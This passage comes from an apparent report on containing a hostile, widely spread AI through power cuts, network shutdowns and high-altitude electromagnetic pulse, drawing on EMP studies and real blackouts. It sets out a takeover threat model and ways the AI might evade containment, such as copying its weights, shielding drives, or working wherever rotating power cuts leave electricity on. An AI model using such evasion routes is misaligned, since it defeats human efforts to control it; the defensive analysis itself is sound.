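Closing chip factories is therefore a poor emergency measure, although it could limit a hostile AI's growth over several years. Cutting power works fast enough for an emergency, but mainly against large sites, and the defenders need the same grid. A blackout could shut down a region's biggest data centers within days but leave a few copies of the AI running on generators.

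The defenders' computers would wear out just as fast. At IBM's failure rates, a government would need 240 to 600 spares to keep 1,000 isolated servers running for a year without repairs. With trained technicians and a stock of small parts, it could manage with far fewer.

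## Electromagnetic pulse: what tests show and what it would cost the defenders

Installed chips wear out too slowly to help defenders in an emergency, but a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere might destroy many of them at once. The explosion produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can damage electronics across a whole region, although no blast or radiation reaches the ground. Vermeer, in a study of internet shutdowns, calls HEMP a possible last resort against an AI that has spread around the world. The evidence on HEMP comes from a few nuclear tests in 1962, laboratory trials on individual pieces of equipment, and a lot of calculation.

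### How the pulse arises and what it harms

About a thousandth of the bomb's energy leaves as gamma rays, according to *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010). The rays that head downward reach denser air 20 to 40 kilometers up and knock electrons off its molecules. Earth's magnetic field turns all these electrons the same way, so they act like the current in a huge transmitting antenna and send a radio pulse to the ground. Engineers call this first part of the pulse E1, and two slower parts follow it.

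| Part | How long it lasts | Peak strength | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Up to a millionth of a second | 50,000 volts per meter | Electronics, especially on long cables; insulators on local power lines |
| E2 | Up to a second | 100 volts per meter | Much the same things as nearby lightning |
| E3 | Seconds to minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Large transformers, the stability of the grid, undersea cables |

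*EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) gives these peak strengths, which are for the worst-affected place on the ground. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which American power companies fund. Ordinary lightning protection should deal with most of E2, unless E1 has just destroyed that protection.

E3 arises when the fireball pushes Earth's magnetic field aside and the heated upper air then rises through the field. Both movements drive slowly varying currents through long conductors on the ground. Solar storms drive similar currents, and one in 1989 took Quebec's power grid from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds.

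The voltage that E1 puts on a short wire is at most the field strength times the wire's length. For a wire one centimeter long, that is:

50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts

Most chips run on a few volts or less, so 500 volts could destroy one, though the pulse may be too short to do so. E3 is too weak to destroy a chip this way. At 85 volts per kilometer, the US EMP Commission's highest planning figure for the mainland United States, it would put less than a thousandth of a volt on the same centimeter of wire. But along 100 kilometers of power line, it would add up to 8,500 volts. E1 is therefore the main danger to a computer, and E3 to the grid that supplies it.

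Walls weaken E1, and engineers measure this shielding in decibels. A shield of *D* decibels divides the field by 10^(*D*/20), so 20 decibels reduces it to a tenth. The table applies this formula to the rules of thumb in *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| Building | Shielding | Field left from 50,000 volts per meter | On a 1 cm wire |
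|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 decibels | 50,000 | 500 volts |
| Masonry | 5 decibels | 28,000 | 280 volts |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 decibels | 16,000 | 160 volts |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 decibels | 5,000 | 50 volts |
| All metal, no windows | 30 decibels | 1,600 | 16 volts |

E1 reaches all the ground within sight of the explosion. If *R* is Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers, and *h* is the height of the burst, the distance along the ground to the horizon is:

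*d* = *R* × arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*)), with the angle in radians

The pulse from a burst at an altitude of 100 kilometers reaches about 1,120 kilometers in every direction, and the pulse from one at 400 kilometers reaches about 2,200. Most of that area gets a far weaker pulse than the place where it is strongest. In an example that Savage and colleagues calculated, the average across the exposed area was about a tenth of the maximum.

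### The tests of 1962

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, 1,400 kilometers away, the electromagnetic pulse set off burglar alarms and air raid sirens, turned some street lights off and others on, and knocked out a microwave telephone link. It also damaged a radio transmitter that scientists were using to study the upper atmosphere, but it did not cause a general blackout in Hawaii.

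The Soviet Union's tests over Kazakhstan the same year are more informative because there was equipment on the ground below. A Russian scientist, Vladimir Loborev, described the results in 1994. An overhead communications line failed, and so did a buried one more than 600 kilometers from the point below the burst. Damaged insulators caused a short circuit on a power line, and some of the wires fell to the ground. Diesel generators failed too, which matters because hospitals and data centers depend on them in a blackout. Savage and colleagues attribute the damage to the insulators and generators to E1, and think the slower parts of the pulse contributed to the failures of the communications lines.

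These lists show what broke but not how much similar equipment kept working, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The measurements were also poor, because physicists had expected a much weaker pulse and the real one exceeded the range of some recording instruments.

The equipment of 1962 was also very different from today's. It used vacuum tubes and heavy mechanical relays, and Savage and colleagues think modern electronics would probably be more vulnerable. Vermeer points out that many modern devices have built-in protection against static shocks, which would help, though how much is unpredictable. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, and no modern city has ever been under such a burst.

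### Why the experts disagree about the grid

The EMP Commission, which Congress created in 2001, published its main reports in 2004 and 2008. The commissioners called high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) "one of a small number of threats" that could have catastrophic consequences for American society (Government Executive, *Commission finds U.S. vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse attack*, 2008). They paid for tests on many kinds of equipment, including cell phones and computer servers (Congressional Research Service, *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*). Some of the vehicles tested stopped working until somebody disconnected the battery. The commission's chairman, William Graham, warned that a year-long national blackout could kill millions of people.

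EPRI (2019) reached a milder conclusion in a three-year study that tested equipment in its own laboratories and modeled attacks specified by Los Alamos National Laboratory. It found that a HEMP could damage much of the grid's electronics and cause a regional collapse, but its results didn't support warnings of a national blackout lasting months or years, as Power Magazine reports. In EPRI's modeling of E3 alone, some bursts blacked out an area the size of several states or more, but none blacked out the whole country.

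The two bodies partly answered different questions. EPRI studied the high-voltage transmission system, while the commission examined everything that depends on electricity and how one failure could cause others. Horton, who led EPRI's work, made the same distinction in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, saying a HEMP "would hit everything." A power company might have every transmission line ready and still be unable to restart a gas plant whose controls had failed.

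Nearly 200 specialists from the armed forces, government, universities and industry met in 2019 as the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). The task force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) objected to EPRI's choice of weapon sizes and burst locations. It also disputed how many protective relays would fail, citing tests that the commission ran in 2003. These relays disconnect a line when something goes wrong on it, so how fast the grid could return depends largely on how many survive.

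Neither side is entirely disinterested. EPRI's funders would have to pay for much of the protection that regulators might require after a more alarming report. The four alarming sources are not independent of one another. William Radasky helped write both the study by Savage and colleagues and the CISA guidelines. The guidelines' other main author, George Baker, was a senior scientist for the commission, and Vermeer takes most of his physics from Savage and colleagues.

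EPRI's tests are the better guide to how transmission equipment would behave, because they are newer and EPRI designed them for that purpose. They are weaker evidence about how long a blackout would last, which also depends on power stations, fuel and telephones. Even the blackout EPRI predicts would be a disaster for a country in the middle of mobilizing, because several states would lose power at once.

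Later work has been mostly modeling. *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2022) suggests how operators could limit E3 damage through the software they already use to run the grid. *Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP*, a 2021 report from Sandia National Laboratories, combines E1 and E3 in one model. It cautions that doing so overstates the danger, because the worst E1 and the worst E3 come from different bursts.

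### What it would take to use HEMP against an AI

Vermeer estimates that each burst would expose only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, to more than three-quarters of the peak field. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so exposing all of it to a field that strong would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts. A tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The bursts could not all happen at once, because each one disturbs the atmosphere, which must recover before the next. Nobody knows how long that takes, and a hostile AI could use the time to shut down and protect some of its machines.

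Vermeer thinks HEMP could work only if four assumptions all hold:

1. A pulse near peak strength would disable enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
2. The United States has enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and go on fighting it.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive nuclear attack of their own.

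Nobody can test the first assumption without setting off a bomb over a modern city. The second is the easiest to meet because the American stockpile contains several thousand warheads, though only some might have suitable designs.

The fourth may be the hardest. To Russia or China, the launch of 150 nuclear missiles would look like the start of a nuclear war. An American president could explain beforehand that the target was an AI, but their governments would have to believe it while the missiles were in the air and their own warning systems might be under the AI's influence. Players in RAND's exercise couldn't agree on whether China or an AI had attacked them, and Chinese officials would face the same problem with less time.

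HEMP is poorly suited to most of the ways a hostile AI might be set up. If the AI is in a few known buildings, Vermeer would rather cut their power. If copies are running in many countries, strong fields have to reach nearly all of them, and 150 bursts would leave nine-tenths of the world's land with weaker fields. An AI with its own robots might keep many of them working, because small battery-powered devices without long cables are fairly resistant to E1, according to CISA, and metal bodies would protect them further. If a state is sheltering the AI, the attack is a nuclear strike on that state.

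### Who would suffer more

The third assumption is doubtful because large data centers are better protected than most of what people depend on. A windowless building weakens the field by a factor of about three if it is concrete and up to about thirty if it is all metal. The fiber-optic cables that connect a data center to the outside carry no current unless they contain metal, and its power usually passes through batteries and surge protection before it reaches the computers. The chillers outside and the electronics that control the generators are more exposed, and backup power can also fail, as the Kazakh generators did. A data center might therefore shut down even if its chips were unharmed, but technicians working for the AI, willingly or not, could then repair it.

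Most of the grid is outdoors. In a typical substation, long control cables run from the yard to the electronics, and they pick up far more of the pulse than the wiring inside a server does. Savage and colleagues also report that strong pulses can burn pinholes in the small transformers that supply houses. Water pumps, traffic signals and most hospitals would lose grid power at the same time, and many of them have less protection and less backup fuel than a large data center.

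A burst at a height of 100 kilometers exposes about 3.9 million square kilometers to some level of E1, nearly half the area of the contiguous United States. About 1 square kilometer in 39 gets a strong field, and the rest get a weaker one. Defenders who used such a burst to disable one cluster of data centers in Virginia would also expose Washington, New York and Chicago.

The defenders would also lose some of their own communications. The disturbed upper atmosphere can block or distort long-distance shortwave radio for minutes to hours, over hundreds or thousands of miles. CISA advises organizations preparing for HEMP to avoid services that use low-orbit satellites, which include Starlink. Their own AI might also be offline, unless they had shielded the computers it ran on.

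The AI's weights would be the easiest thing to protect from a pulse. CISA's lowest-cost advice for spare electronics is to unplug them and wrap them in aluminum foil or put them in a metal container. That would protect a storage drive holding a copy of the AI at least as well as it protects a spare radio.

### Protecting the equipment people need

Defenders have reason to protect their own equipment even if they never consider using HEMP. A nuclear-armed state acting for the AI might use it against them, and much of the protection also helps against lightning and ordinary power surges. CISA sets out four levels of protection, based on how long an organization can tolerate an outage.

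| Level | Longest acceptable outage | Main measures | Fuel and food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than a few hours | Lightning surge protectors; spare equipment unplugged and wrapped | One week |
| 2 | Hours | Surge protectors made for EMP; metal-free fiber-optic cables; batteries that filter the power supply | One week |
| 3 | Minutes | Racks or rooms with at least 30 decibels of shielding | 30 days |
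| 4 | Seconds | Military standards, with at least 80 decibels of shielding | 30 days or more |

The first two levels need products that factories already mass-produce. Commercial electronics have to pass a test in which a fast pulse of about 500 volts enters through a data cable. CISA estimates that HEMP might put 4,000 volts on such a cable in a typical case, so a surge protector would need to reduce the voltage by a factor of four to eight. An ordinary lightning protector can often do that, although it reacts too slowly to stop the start of the pulse. Surge protectors wear out as they absorb surges, so a country would need spares for all of them.

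Shielded rooms take more skill. The metal has to surround the equipment completely, because even a narrow seam lets some of the pulse in. Every pipe needs a continuous weld where it passes through the wall, every power cable needs a filter, and the doors need conductive seals. Air can enter through metal tubes that are too narrow for the pulse to travel through. Somebody has to test the room regularly, since a worn door seal or a new cable can ruin the shielding.

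CISA expects Level 3 protection to cost far less than 1 percent of the system's price at many sites. Level 4 adds 1 to 5 percent if engineers include it from the start, or $100,000 to $500,000 for a new $10 million control room. Adding it to an existing building costs more, so a country that waited for the crisis would pay more for less protection.

Few places need Level 4. In slides from March 2026, the American telecommunications standards group ATIS argues that civilian operators already cope with outages after storms and floods and don't need military shielding. Its rule is "Disruption is acceptable, damage is not." Under that rule, a country could spend its money protecting many telephone exchanges and waterworks well enough to restart, and reserve the best shielding for a few sites. The US government has already built some of these sites. *EMP Mitigation Best Practices*, a 2022 Homeland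 Security guide, describes protected shelters in Massachusetts from which emergency officials could keep a radio station on the air, with living quarters and rations for the staff.

Repair crews would also need test equipment and paper diagrams, because some damage is invisible. Savage and colleagues warn that a protective relay might seem fine after the pulse but fail to act during the next line fault. Crews would have to check thousands of relays before they could trust the grid again.

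### Short-range microwave devices

Non-nuclear electromagnetic weapons, such as the microwave devices armies are testing against drones, send a narrow beam or a series of pulses at a nearby target. CISA puts the field outside a building under such an attack at around 10,000 volts per meter, a fifth of the HEMP benchmark. But the frequencies are higher, so more of the energy gets through windows and equipment cases. The effect weakens quickly with distance and there is no E3, so the surrounding grid would mostly be safe.

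Vermeer left microwave weapons out of his assessment because he thought they would be hard to use on a global scale. Using them against one known data center would avoid the regional damage and nuclear risk of HEMP. But a crew close enough to use one could probably cut the building's power instead, which would leave the computers usable afterward.

The AI's human helpers might have more use for such a device than its opponents. They could disable unshielded equipment near a shielded room, or an emergency radio station, without getting past the guards. The shielding that CISA recommends at Levels 3 and 4 covers microwave frequencies up to 10 gigahertz as well as HEMP, so a government could use it to protect a few sites against both threats.

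## How people fared in long blackouts and network shutdowns

A government could order its own country's power or networks off to stop a hostile AI, without needing a nuclear weapon. Its people would then have to live without them until somebody removed the threat. No government has tried this against a hostile AI, but storms, accidents, wars and censors have cut off millions of people for anything from hours to months. Researchers can treat these events as natural experiments.

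### What fails first

*What happens during a blackout* (2011), written by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues for the German parliament's technology assessment office, examines what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. It draws on expert reports, interviews with water companies and disaster officials, and records of shorter blackouts. The table gives its estimates.

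| Service | What happens without grid power |
|---|---|
| Home internet and most landline phones | Fail at once |
| Mobile networks | Overload within minutes; masts last 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Emergency services' digital radio | Base stations last about 2 hours |
| Fuel pumps | Most stop at once; private traffic falls sharply after a day |
| Card payments and cash machines | Fail early; many banks close after a few days |
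| Tap water | Pressure falls after 4 to 8 hours; tanks run dry in about a day without generators |
| Sewage | Pumps without backup stop at once; treatment plants have fuel for about 5 days |
| Refrigeration | Chilled medicines in pharmacies spoil within a day; few food warehouses have power for more than 2 days |
| Food shops | Shelves empty within a few days |
| Hospitals | Fuel lasts 1 to 2 days; medical care nears collapse within a week |

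A telephone call needs every part of the network between the two callers to work, so the well-protected central exchanges don't help once the local ones fail. Hospital generators supply only 5 to 10 percent of normal demand, which is enough for emergency surgery and ventilators but not for scanners, kitchens or general hot water.

Delivering fuel is the common problem. Germany keeps large reserves by law, and tanker trucks can fill up by gravity at many depots. But somebody without a working telephone has to arrange deliveries to hospitals, waterworks and farms. Pigs and poultry in large barns may die within hours if their ventilation stops.

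The estimates for the first hours have some support from real events. After heavy snow cut power in the Münsterland region in 2005, 88 percent of 592 residents surveyed couldn't use their landlines and 73 percent couldn't use their mobile phones. In the North American blackout of 2003, which affected 50 million people, about a third of the computer networks in the area lost their internet connections. Radio was the best source of news because many people had battery-powered sets. The estimates for the second week are mostly expert judgment. Some of the 2011 figures may also be optimistic now, because about half of German landlines were analog at the time and drew power from the telephone exchange.

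Spain and Portugal went through the first part of this sequence on April 28, 2025. A rapid rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another, and at 12:33 p.m. all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Euronews (2025) reports that millions couldn't travel by train, pay by card or get to work. Three members of one Spanish family died from fumes, probably from a home generator.

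Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. The outage therefore ended before most of the problems with food and sewage could begin.

### Counting the dead in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, caused a much longer blackout. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. After a month, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had grid power. Dialysis centers ran short of fuel, clean water and working telephones, and some had to bring in generators and water filters from the mainland. *Social media usage reveals recovery of small businesses after natural hazard events* estimates that the storm stopped normal business in San Juan for 104 days.

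For months the official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64, because officials had to confirm every storm death individually. Researchers instead estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) compares monthly death records with those from 2010 to 2016. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compares death certificates with those from a year earlier. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* describes an estimate commissioned by the government.

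| Source | Period | Excess deaths | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spagat and van Weezel | September and October 2017 | 910 | 440 to 1,390 |
| Cowan and colleagues | Mid-September 2017 to March 2018 | 1,650 | Simple difference |
| George Washington University | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |
| Kishore and colleagues | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |

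The highest estimate has the widest range because the survey was small. The surveyed households reported 38 deaths after the storm, when about 23 would have been normal. Each person in the sample represented about 320 people on the island, so three more or three fewer deaths would have changed the estimate by nearly a thousand.

Migration explains much of the gap between the other estimates. About 241,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, left Puerto Rico between the storm and the end of February. The island normally had around 2,450 deaths a month. With 8 percent fewer people, it might have expected about 200 fewer deaths a month, so if the monthly total had stayed the same, about 200 of those deaths would have been excess. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because the people who left were mostly young.

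A critic at the Cato Institute estimates the toll at about 1,100 and objects that the university publicized only the higher of its two scenarios. The university defended its figure in *Statement Issued by Milken Institute School of Public Health* (2018). Spagat and van Weezel think the real disagreement is about deaths from November onward, since nearly all the studies based on death records found around 1,000 excess deaths by the end of October. A total near 3,000 is plausible if the migration adjustment is about right.

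Three thousand deaths is roughly one for every 1,100 residents. In the survey, households went without electricity for an average of 84 of the first 102 days, without water for 68 and without mobile coverage for 41. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or missed medical care. Cowan and colleagues found that the death rate from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose by 43 percent, while the rate for cancer hardly changed. The hurricane also destroyed roads and homes, so the blackout can't account for every death. On the other hand, ships and aircraft brought in food, fuel and medical supplies the whole time.

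### Texas, Ukraine and Cuba

In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants in Texas, and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. It later said the grid had been less than five minutes from collapse. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Utilities planned to rotate the cuts, but they had to keep supplying circuits that served hospitals and other essential services. That left too few other circuits to rotate between, so some homes had no power for days. Utilities also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as essential, which left the power plants with even less fuel.

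In a University of Houston survey, 69 percent of Texans said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and nearly half said they had lost running water. The state health department counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from the cold. BuzzFeed News estimated around 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, using the same general approach as the Puerto Rico studies. Even 246 deaths is a lot for an outage lasting days, which suggests that the season of an outage may matter as much as its length.

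Ukraine has endured blackouts every winter since October 2022, when Russia began systematic attacks on its power system. Utilities cut power on published schedules that leave people a few hours of electricity at a time to cook, charge batteries and pump water. Thousands of public shelters, called Points of Invincibility, offer heat, power and internet access. In January 2026, during severe cold, one attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating. The mayor urged residents who could leave to do so, and later said some 600,000 had left that month.

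Ukraine's case is the closest of these to a war with a hostile AI, because an enemy keeps attacking the power grid while crews repair it. But the war makes deaths from the blackouts very hard to count, and Ukraine has imported electricity and received transformers, generators and money from its allies.

Cuba's whole grid collapsed five times between October 2024 and September 2025, and again in 2026. The country's power plants are old and it can't afford enough fuel. Even between collapses, many Cubans have had power for only a few hours a day, and they cook on charcoal or wood when it fails. The government has closed schools and sent home workers it considers nonessential. So a society can keep going for years on very little electricity, though with great hardship. More than a million Cubans have emigrated since 2021, partly because of the blackouts.

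### Losing the internet but keeping the power

If a hostile AI had spread across many computers, defenders might cut the networks and leave the power on. Iran and Russia have done this for other purposes. Iran cut most access to the global internet for several days during its war with Israel in June 2025. It did so again on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and began restoring service about three weeks later. When the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February, Iran imposed another shutdown that lasted weeks.

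Iran had spent years building a domestic network so that banks, government offices and local apps could keep working without foreign connections. This helped, but early in the January shutdown the authorities also restricted domestic services and telephone calls. Many small businesses that sold through foreign apps lost nearly all their customers. Security forces killed thousands of protesters during the shutdown, and people still dispute the number, partly because witnesses couldn't get information out. A government that built the means to shut down an AI could misuse them in the same way.

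Russia's shutdowns have been more selective. Since May 2025, regional authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet, usually saying that Ukrainian drones might use it to navigate. One monitoring group counted more than 2,000 local shutdowns in July 2025. Wired home internet mostly kept working, so people could often go home to send a message or pay a bill. In September, the government introduced a list of approved services that would keep working on mobile phones during a shutdown, including its own public services site, online shops and Yandex.

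A list of approved services that stay online makes a shutdown much easier to live with. It would be less useful against an AI, which might already control one of those services or communicate through it. The list also helps only if the services are working, and many of Yandex's weren't after the strikes of October 2026.

These cases suggest that people can manage for weeks without much of the internet, but neither country shut down everything at once. Power companies, railways and banks kept their internal links.

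### What a million people need each day

Germany designs its emergency wells to supply 15 liters of water per person a day, enough for drinking, cooking and minimal hygiene. A common planning figure for food aid is 2,100 kilocalories per person. For a million people, that makes:

- Water: 1,000,000 × 15 liters = 15,000 cubic meters
- Food: 1,000,000 × 2,100 kilocalories = 2.1 billion kilocalories, or 600 tonnes of grain at 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram

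A standard German emergency well yields 6 cubic meters of water an hour for 15 hours a day, or 90 cubic meters a day. At 15 liters per person per day, a million people would need 167 wells. Germany has about 5,200, enough for 31 million people, or fewer than two in five residents. Trucks carrying 30 cubic meters each would need to make 500 trips a day to supply a million people with the same amount.

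Pumping the water takes little energy. Raising 15,000 cubic meters by 50 meters requires about 2 megawatt-hours, or perhaps 4 with ordinary losses, which diesel generators could supply with about 1,100 liters of fuel a day. The average power is 170 kilowatts, about what four copies of the Kimi K3 model would use. Treating the water and pushing it through city pipes would take more, but a country could still supply drinking water with a tiny part of its normal electricity.

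The grain would fill only 24 trucks of 25 tonnes each a day, and a month's supply would weigh 18,000 tonnes. The water weighs 25 times as much as the grain, so it makes sense to pump water locally and store food in advance. People can't live well on dry wheat alone, so they would also need mills, cooking fuel and some fats and protein, and babies and many patients would need special food. Petermann and colleagues suggest equipping one food shop for every 10,000 residents to operate in a disaster. A million people would have 100 such shops, each handing out about 6 tonnes of grain a day.

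### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

Warnings about a long national blackout often include an estimate that up to 90 percent of Americans could die within a year. The figure appears in *The EMP Threat* (Pry, 2015), a statement to Congress by a prominent campaigner for protection against electromagnetic pulse (EMP). According to Power Magazine, the former CIA director James Woolsey gave a Senate committee estimates of two-thirds and 90 percent, and referred its members to the EMP Commission's 2008 report.

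The figure's best-known source is a hearing on July 10, 2008. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the plot of *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel by William Forstchen in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after a pulse attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered, "We think that is in the correct range," as quoted by the advocacy group High Frontier (2016). Bartlett had sponsored the commission, according to Militarist Monitor's *About the EMP Commission*.

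Graham reasoned that the country had never lost its infrastructure while it had 300 million people, most of whom didn't produce their own food. He thought that about 30 million of them, or 10 percent, could survive in a basically rural economy like that of earlier times. Another commissioner, Lowell Wood, made a similar comparison with the 1880s. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes him as saying that deaths would run into the tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more," and that most Americans would die.

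The National Interest also calls the idea that the commission took its warning from the novel a "preposterous falsehood." That is fair for the general warning, since the commission had been studying the danger for years. The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) repeats the warning, saying that the survival of a majority of the population could be at stake. But the support offered for the 90 percent figure is a historical comparison, without a model of how many people would die from each cause.

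The comparison is also weak. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but 50 million in 1880 and 63 million in 1890, so using the 1880s instead could double the estimated number of survivors. Americans in the 1880s had horses, hand tools and farming skills that most people now lack, but modern Americans would start with trucks, tractors, some stored fuel and far more grain. At the rate worked out above, 340 million people would need about 75 million tonnes of grain a year, and American farmers harvest close to 400 million tonnes of corn alone. Most of that corn goes to animals and fuel, but people could eat it. Mass starvation in the first year would therefore come mainly from a failure to move and process food, unless the blackout began just before a harvest that nobody could bring in.

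If the whole country had Puerto Rico's death rate, about 300,000 Americans would die in six months, a thousandth of the number the claim implies. This comparison doesn't refute the claim, because outside help reached people in nearly all these cases. The mainland supplied Puerto Rico, other states helped Texas, and even Cuba received some foreign fuel. If a whole continent had shut down to stop an AI, there might be nobody to send insulin, chlorine or spare parts, and deaths could rise steeply as local stocks ran out. There is no good evidence for the 90 percent figure, but the evidence is also too weak to produce a reliable estimate.

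### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start because their pumps, fans and controls must run before they can generate any. When the whole grid is dead, operators perform a black start. They begin with a plant that can start without outside power, often a hydroelectric dam or a small gas turbine with batteries or a diesel engine. That plant then sends power along a chosen line to start a larger one.

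At each step of restoring power, operators have to keep supply and demand almost equal. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once can slow the generators and shut everything down again. After a long outage, refrigerators and heaters all switch on together, so a neighborhood may draw far more power than usual. Once separate sections are running, operators match their voltage and timing before joining them.

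Portugal restarted its grid from one hydroelectric and one gas plant. Spain used its own dams and power from France and Morocco. Cuba had more trouble in October 2024, when its grid collapsed several more times during the restart and took about four days to recover.

A hostile AI might attack a grid while people were restarting it. In 2016, the US defense research agency DARPA began a program to prepare for a black start, which is restarting a grid after a total outage, during a cyberattack (DARPA 2021). The goal was to restore service within seven days, according to Daily Energy Insider. The program's best-known trial ran from November 1 to 7, 2018, on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, New York. DARPA separated part of the island's grid from the rest, and the participants imagined that the whole country had been without power for weeks (Defense One 2018).

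DARPA tested seven research projects in an exercise on real power lines carrying 13,200 volts, E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reports. Two mock utilities had to restore power substation by substation, starting with a generator, and then synchronize their systems, according to CyberScoop. One had to supply an essential site with power from the other. Meanwhile, security researchers tried to keep the equipment free of malicious software. The organizers kept adding setbacks. Newman (2018) describes a mid-exercise attack that tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, so the crews had to start again.

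By May 2020 the program had held six such exercises, three of them on Plum Island. The University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (2020) reports that in the sixth, three utilities had to restore their own lines and connect them while under attack. These exercises are much tougher tests than tabletop discussions. But a few miles of line on an island are far simpler than a national grid, and the attackers were people following a plan. T&D World notes that utilities have never had to attempt a joint black start after a real cyberattack, possibly without telephones or the internet.

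### Shutting down on purpose

A planned shutdown could avoid some of this. Operators could leave a few dams and small plants running at low output, so they would not have to restart the grid from nothing. They could bring trains into stations, fill water tanks and stop factories safely before cutting the power. Hospitals could take in fuel, and households could store water and withdraw cash.

Some utilities already warn people before cutting their power. In October 2019, California's largest utility cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses to prevent its lines from starting wildfires. It had notified many of them a day or two ahead, but more than half of the mobile masts in Marin County still stopped working. South Africa rationed electricity on more than 300 days in 2023, usually in blocks of two to four hours, and people could look up their area's schedule in advance.

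Both methods are riskier against an AI. A public warning might reach it, giving it time to copy its weights or start its generators. Rotating cuts give every home some electricity, but they also power every computer some of the time, so the AI could work wherever the power was on and resume elsewhere later. A government could give less notice of the real shutdown if it got people to keep supplies at all times and held regular drills.

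Supplying a few places continuously would suit containment better. Petermann and colleagues recommend "isolated networks", small local grids that can run when the main one fails. A solar farm, a hydroelectric plant or a sewage works burning its own biogas could power a hospital, a waterworks and some food shops. The same equipment would help after a storm. But engineers have to prepare the switches and controls beforehand, because many solar panels and small generators shut off automatically when they lose the main grid.

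Officials would also need a tested list of places where the power should stay on. It would have to include telephone exchanges, sewage pumps, fuel depots and the homes of people who rely on medical equipment, unless there was a plan to move those people somewhere with power. Texas utilities had a list, but it left out some of the gas facilities.

Someone would also have to inspect the computers on each local grid for copies of the AI. A one-megawatt grid could run about 25 copies of Kimi K3 if it supplied nothing else, and the machines for a single copy would fit in a hospital basement. Operators could find one by comparing the power each building used with what its known equipment needed, preferably using meters that weren't connected to any network.

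## Organizations that went back to paper and manual control

A hospital with power from a small local grid would still have to work without computers if its staff couldn't trust them. Many organizations have had to do this after cyberattacks, usually involving ransomware, which scrambles files so that criminals can sell the owner the key. Their experience shows roughly how much work people can do with paper, telephones and hand-operated switches. In every case, though, the victim's suppliers, banks and outside specialists still had working computers.

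### Six attacks

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and switched off about 30 substations, leaving roughly 225,000 customers without power. They also wiped computers and disabled the equipment operators needed to switch the substations back on remotely. The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand.

On June 27, 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its office computers to a destructive program called NotPetya. Russian military hackers had aimed it at Ukraine and spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Maersk's ships could still sail, but 17 of its 76 port terminals had trouble handling containers. Staff took bookings through private email accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets while technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

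In March 2019, ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminum producer Norsk Hydro, which put up paper notices telling employees not to connect to its network. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The plants that press aluminum into shapes for windows and cars had a harder time, because they needed the details of each customer's order.

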